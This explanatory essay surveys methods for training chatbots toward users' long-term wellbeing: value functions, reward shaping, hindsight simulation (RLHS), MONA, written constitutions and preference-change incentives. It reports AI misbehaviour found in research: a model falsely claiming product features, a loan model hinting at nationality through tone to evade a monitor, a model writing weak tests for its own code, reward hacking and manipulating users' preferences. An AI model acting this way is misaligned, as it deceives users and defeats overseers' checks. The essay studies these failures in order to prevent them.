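A chess player who gives up a bishop for a better position can learn from the move before the game ends by judging the new position. Similarly, AI systems can learn from judgements about where their actions are likely to lead. These judgements might come from a statistical model, a rater who has seen a simulation of the consequences, an expert who reads the AI's advice, or a written set of principles.

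### Forecasts learned from experience

In reinforcement learning, a value function forecasts the total reward still to come from a situation s:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after that, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With an accurate value function, a designer could score each step immediately by checking whether it led to a situation with a higher value.

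Temporal-difference learning estimates these values without waiting for the final outcome. When the system goes from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r, the algorithm updates its forecast:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The bracket is the gap between the old forecast and a slightly later one, and α sets how far the algorithm moves towards the later one. Suppose a chatbot's users are unhappy at work, and the only reward is 1 for each user who is satisfied with their job a year later. The algorithm currently gives a value of 0.4 to the stage where a user is only complaining and 0.7 to the stage where they have talked to their manager. If α is 0.1 and γ is 1, then when a user moves from the first stage to the second, the algorithm raises the value of the first to 0.4 + 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.43 that same day, before any reward has arrived.

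The algorithm still needs real outcomes. If it gave every situation a value of 0.9 and never received a year-end result, the bracket would always be zero and it would never correct a wrong value. Outcomes also take time to affect the values of earlier situations. In the simplest version, with all values starting at zero, the first completed record changes only the value of the last situation before the outcome. Someone who talks to the chatbot once a fortnight has 26 conversations in a year, so the algorithm needs 26 completed records before the value of the first conversation changes. Going through the same records repeatedly speeds this up.

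A designer who uses a value function trusts a model's forecast, which is based on what happened to earlier users. The forecast can be wrong for the same reasons as a surrogate index. For example, employees who talked to their manager without prompting may have done well because they were confident. A chatbot that pushed everyone to do the same would then do less good than forecast.

Designers can also turn forecasts into extra rewards for early steps, but a careless bonus can make the wrong behaviour pay. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described a simulated bicycle that earned a bonus for moving towards its goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell published a remedy in 1999, potential-based shaping. The designer gives each situation a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this bonus to the reward for going from s to s′:

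bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When γ is 1, moving away subtracts exactly as much reward as moving closer added. The table continues the example of the unhappy employee, with the forecasts as potentials and the potential set to zero once the year is over.

| Step | Change in potential | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| User lists what is wrong with the job | 0.4 to 0.5 | +0.1 |
| User talks to their manager | 0.5 to 0.7 | +0.2 |
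| Year ends | 0.7 to 0 | −0.7 |

The intermediate potentials cancel out, so the bonuses always add up to −0.4. A good year therefore scores 0.6 instead of 1, and a bad year scores −0.4 instead of 0. The difference is still 1, so the same policy is best with or without the bonuses.

As Anderson and colleagues point out, shaping helps assign credit to earlier steps but can't specify what the reward should be. If a company chose daily use as its objective, shaping would only help the chatbot learn sooner how to increase daily use. The guarantee also depends on the year-end entries in the last row of the table. If the company ended training after the final conversation and left those entries out, the chatbot's total reward would be the last potential minus the first. It would then learn to bring users into whatever situation the forecast overrates.

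### Feedback after simulated consequences

People who rate advice as soon as they hear it are also making a forecast, and a chatbot can influence that forecast by exaggerating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove this incentive by showing raters some simulated consequences first. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and it has four steps:

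1. The chatbot gives its advice.
2. A person, or a language model playing one, decides what to do.
3. A world model, which predicts what happens next, generates the consequences without using the conversation.
4. A rater who knows both the conversation and the consequences judges the advice.

Their main test was an online shop. A customer needed, for example, a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot knew which of three televisions had it. The customer's true benefit was −1 for a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

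A larger language model played the customers and raters during training. When it rated conversations straight away, the small model, Llama-2-7B, learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average benefit to customers was −0.71. When the larger model gave its ratings after seeing simulated consequences, satisfaction was 0.41 and the benefit was 0.18. The benefit was still positive, at 0.12, when Llama-2-7B generated the consequences itself.

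Liang and colleagues then had 200 people make one buying decision each, with help from one of two versions of a similar model.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

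People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, so a company that compared immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest one. But nobody in the study had to live with a purchase. A session took about five minutes, and the researchers knew the outcome in advance.

This method relies on the world model's forecast. In a shop, the world model only has to check whether a product has a feature, but to simulate someone leaving a job, it has to generate a plausible account of the year that follows. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model give the chatbot no incentive to mislead people, because its words can't affect those errors. This is true of how the chatbot words its advice, but the advice still affects which course of action is simulated, so the chatbot can learn to recommend actions whose results the world model overestimates.

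The simulation also has to end after some number of steps, N. Liang and colleagues prove that ignoring everything after that changes the comparison between two policies by at most a fraction γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference. With a discount of 1% a day (γ = 0.99), that limit is 73% for a 30-day simulation and 2.5% for a one-year one.

Even accurate hindsight can miss a better option that the user didn't choose. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight mentioned only one, for $950, although another cost $770. The $950 dishwasher had the racks, and the simulated consequences covered only the product the customer bought, so they didn't reveal the cheaper one. Follow-up interviews have the same weakness. Someone who stayed in a job on a chatbot's advice may be content a year later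 because they never found out how much better the alternative was.

### Approval from an overseer who thinks ahead

A system that learns from later results may also learn to influence those results in ways nobody wanted. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to prevent this by keeping later results out of training. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, and its authors work at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a with the highest value of

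r(s, a) + γV(s′)

which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. MONA uses

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A is an overseer's opinion of how much the action will help later. The overseer forms this opinion without seeing what the action leads to. Since later rewards don't affect how the system learns earlier steps, training gives it no incentive to set up a trick that pays off later.

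One experiment used invented loan applications. A language model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. For example, it described a teacher's finances more doubtfully when the application called her English than when it called her Welsh. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

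In another experiment, a model wrote tests for its own code. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were correct but so easy that poor code could pass them. With MONA, it earned a lower reward but wrote better code.

A chatbot trained to improve users' wellbeing might learn a similar trick. If its reward came from a satisfaction survey after six months, it could learn to lower users' expectations in the first month. Under MONA, a counsellor might instead score each reply by how much they expected it to help, and the survey would not be used in training.

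Using judgement in place of waiting means trusting the overseer's foresight, which a persuasive reply can mislead. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't prevent sycophancy, because flattery is rewarded within a single step. Overseers may also be bad at forecasting. People predict even their own feelings poorly, and a counsellor who has read one conversation knows much less about the user than the user does. Even with a good overseer, the system can't learn a strategy whose value the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

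Liang and colleagues want raters to see the consequences of advice, but Farquhar and colleagues want to hide them. To show the danger of hindsight, they had a frozen model make the loan decisions and used its results as the approval. The model in training went back to hinting at nationality through its tone. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that overseers should rely on foresight and that designers should deal with flattery in other ways.

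Hindsight seems the better choice for a chatbot whose main fault is flattery, because MONA would leave the flattery in place. Farquhar and colleagues themselves considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025. Their concern matters more for a chatbot that remembers its users and acts for them over months, because it has more chances to shape the results that raters will see.

### Written principles

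A company can also write down what it thinks is good for users in the long run and train a model to follow it. Anthropic published such a document, which it calls a constitution, for its Claude models in January 2026. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company uses the constitution in training to produce synthetic data and rank responses.

Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, ask Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Claude should avoid sycophancy and shouldn't encourage people to use or rely on it more than is good for them. Askell and Carlsmith consider reliance acceptable if the person would "endorse [it] on reflection". For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills probably does. If a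 person depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

The forecast behind these principles comes from what Askell and Carlsmith call "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a good presence in someone's life. People generally see flattery and isolation as corrosive, and honesty and support for someone's growth as signs of real care. This is valuable evidence about an expensive objective, because generations of people have seen how friendships and advice turn out over decades. But that experience is with people, who get tired and have lives of their own, and nobody has watched someone spend decades with an adviser that is available all night.

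Principles also leave the model to decide difficult questions of degree. A chatbot could harm a lonely user by never mentioning other people, or by mentioning them so often that the user feels dismissed. Denton and colleagues add that training on written principles still generally involves judging outputs in isolation, so it can miss harm that builds up over many conversations. The model may also fail to follow the principles, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to them. The company would still need some follow-ups to find out whether the principles improve users' lives.

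### A mode trained for wellbeing

Denton and colleagues use the term *alignment myopia* for a narrow focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to later consequences. They object to short-sighted judgements of what is good for people. The myopia in MONA is in the learning process, which is combined with a far-sighted judge, so a developer could use MONA and still avoid alignment myopia.

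Denton and colleagues draw their main warning from recommender systems, where platforms that turned from clicks to "long-term value" mostly measured it by retention. They also describe costs that fall on whole groups. AI can help each person come up with ideas while making everyone's ideas more alike. People who get answers on demand may also learn less, and so contribute less to shared knowledge. Following up with individual users wouldn't reveal these losses.

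Denton and colleagues call for ways to turn long-term studies into training objectives, but Anderson and colleagues more concretely propose that each provider offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that it trains and evaluates for long-term wellbeing. Users would also choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks problems through with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the chatbot disagrees, it should briefly explain why, referring to the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user can overrule it. It would also look for patterns such as disrupted sleep or repeated requests for reassurance, and could respond by slowing the conversation down or pointing out the pattern.

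The mode could use any of Anderson and colleagues' three kinds of training signal. The table lists these signals by how much late-arriving evidence they need, starting with the least.

| Signal | Example | Late evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Features of a single reply | The reply comforts the user without endorsing a doubtful belief | Proof that the feature leads to better outcomes |
| Forecast from part of a conversation | A value model predicts that the user will regret a decision | Earlier conversations with known outcomes |
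| Comparison of whole conversations | One user gained clarity and another wishes they had seen the problem sooner | Later reports from both users |

All three depend on late outcomes at some point, but two of them reduce how often the company must collect those outcomes. Comparing whole conversations still requires waiting, but nobody has to work out which reply made the difference. A company with few follow-ups could train on the other two signals and use the comparisons only to check whether those signals still work.

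Anderson and colleagues also want separate targets for qualities such as helpfulness, truthfulness and respect for the user's control over their own life, with explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement. A single score could hide a trade-off between these qualities.

A provider could instead leave training unchanged and rely on instructions and app design. Anderson and colleagues reply that such measures would keep conflicting with a model trained for approval. That may be true over long conversations, but researchers have already made one model behave in sycophantic or challenging ways without retraining it. A provider could test a coach built this way on users for a few months before paying to train one.

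### Paternalism, privacy and cost

Critics worry that a chatbot trained for wellbeing would moralise and impose its makers' values, especially since people and cultures disagree about what makes a good life. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement and be free to leave. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people.

This is a good answer for an adult who asks for a coach, since hiring a human coach isn't paternalistic either. But relying on people to ask limits how many the mode would help, because few users of online platforms adjust such settings, and those who most enjoy flattery seem unlikely to choose a chatbot that challenges them.

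Written principles reach everyone by default, so the objection applies more strongly to them. Askell and Carlsmith try to answer it by treating moralising as a fault and asking Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. A chatbot trained for approval also influences people's decisions, so no default is neutral, which helps their case.

Using judgement reduces the privacy problem. Training on simulated consequences, overseer approval or written principles requires data on users' later lives only to check the judgements. But the proposed monitoring of users' sleep and dependence would require the chatbot to analyse weeks or months of private conversations. That is hard to reconcile with the minimal data collection that Anderson and colleagues want, unless users keep control of the records.

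The cost objection is that late outcomes will always be too expensive to train on. Alignment researchers disagree about whether this is true of long tasks in general. Those who think it is point out that training needs feedback on a huge number of attempts, while a decision to release or withdraw a system needs it only once. Developers might therefore be able to spend 1,000 to 10,000 times as much on each evaluation of a finished system as on feedback for each training attempt.

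They also argue that long tasks differ in kind from short ones. Adding to someone's knowledge in ten minutes means telling them something, but over a year it might mean doing original research. They expect systems to handle long tasks mainly by learning to follow instructions in general, with little training on long-run results. Measurements of those results would then remain a fairly reliable check, because no system would have learned to exploit them.

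Others think there is only about an even chance that long-run outcomes will prove too expensive to train on. It seems possible to collect ten thousand past examples of year-long plans, and a model that already understands the world might need few of them. Predicting a later verdict on behaviour may also be much easier than producing behaviour that earns a good one. If training works for tasks lasting from a second to a month, it already works across a more than millionfold range of durations, and going from a month to two years adds a factor of only 24. Developers will also have a commercial reason to try, because many of the most useful tasks take a long time. However, if developers select systems for good verdicts after a year, those systems might learn to please the evaluator at one year, with worse results after that.

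Collecting 10,000 year-long records of wellbeing is affordable, since a single comparison of two chatbots can need more people than that, but each record provides little information. Suppose a change in the chatbot's behaviour raises wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations, and half of the 10,000 people experience it. The measured difference would be about 2.5 times its standard error, which is enough to answer one question about the chatbot's behaviour, but training a reward model requires answers to a great many. Year-long plans with clearer results, such as building a product, may be much easier to learn from. For wellbeing, late outcomes look more useful for checking judgements than for replacing them.

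### Changing what satisfies people

Even if a company could easily train a chatbot on users' own verdicts a year later, the chatbot might still earn good verdicts by changing the users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. For an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction, it might be easier to soothe her worries about her health than to help her eat well. Alice would then eat badly but be truly satisfied, so a follow-up interview would record a success.

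Standard methods assume that a person's reward function stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's state of mind, which the AI system can influence. In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first attempt to draw him in has a reward of −100, but once he believes the theories, each further one has a reward of +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans more than two steps ahead.

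They also prove a more general result for a simple case where a person can permanently switch from one set of preferences to another. If the new preferences allow a higher average reward, a system with a long enough horizon always has an incentive to cause the switch.

Shortening the horizon removes only some of these incentives. A system that looks one step ahead can't carry out a slow campaign of persuasion, but it will still use clickbait, which works immediately. A system that looks further ahead can take into account that clickbait reduces trust, but it also has an incentive to persuade people slowly.

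Another approach is to choose more carefully whose verdict counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for making this choice and find a flaw in each. The table shows five of the rules.

| Whose verdict counts | Reason | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores what they wanted before the system influenced them |
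| The person at the start | The system gains nothing directly by changing their wishes | Can hold them to wishes they would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without AI | Allows for natural change | Gives up improvements that AI could help them make |
| Every version of the person | Permits only what all versions prefer to having no AI | May permit almost nothing |

Follow-up interviews, hindsight ratings and comparisons based on later regret all rely on the person's judgement at the end. Their judgement at the start isn't a safe replacement. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that followed his original wish would keep him working as a poet and make him miserable.

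The objection is sound, but it doesn't justify avoiding all influence. People go to teachers and therapists partly to change what they want. Anderson and colleagues' coach provides a partial safeguard, because the user agrees to the challenge beforehand and can overrule it later, so both the earlier and the current person have a say. But the chatbot may already have influenced the user by the time they decide whether to overrule it. Askell and Carlsmith's test of what a person would endorse on reflection has the same weakness if months of conversation with the chatbot have shaped that reflection.

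Carroll and colleagues define a system's influence as the difference between how someone's preferences change with it and how they would have changed without it. A company can estimate the average difference using a randomised control group, so it could ask both the chatbot's users and the control group what they want from life as well as how satisfied they are. If the users were more satisfied but had abandoned more of their original goals, the company would have to find out whether they had outgrown those goals or the chatbot had talked them into settling for less.
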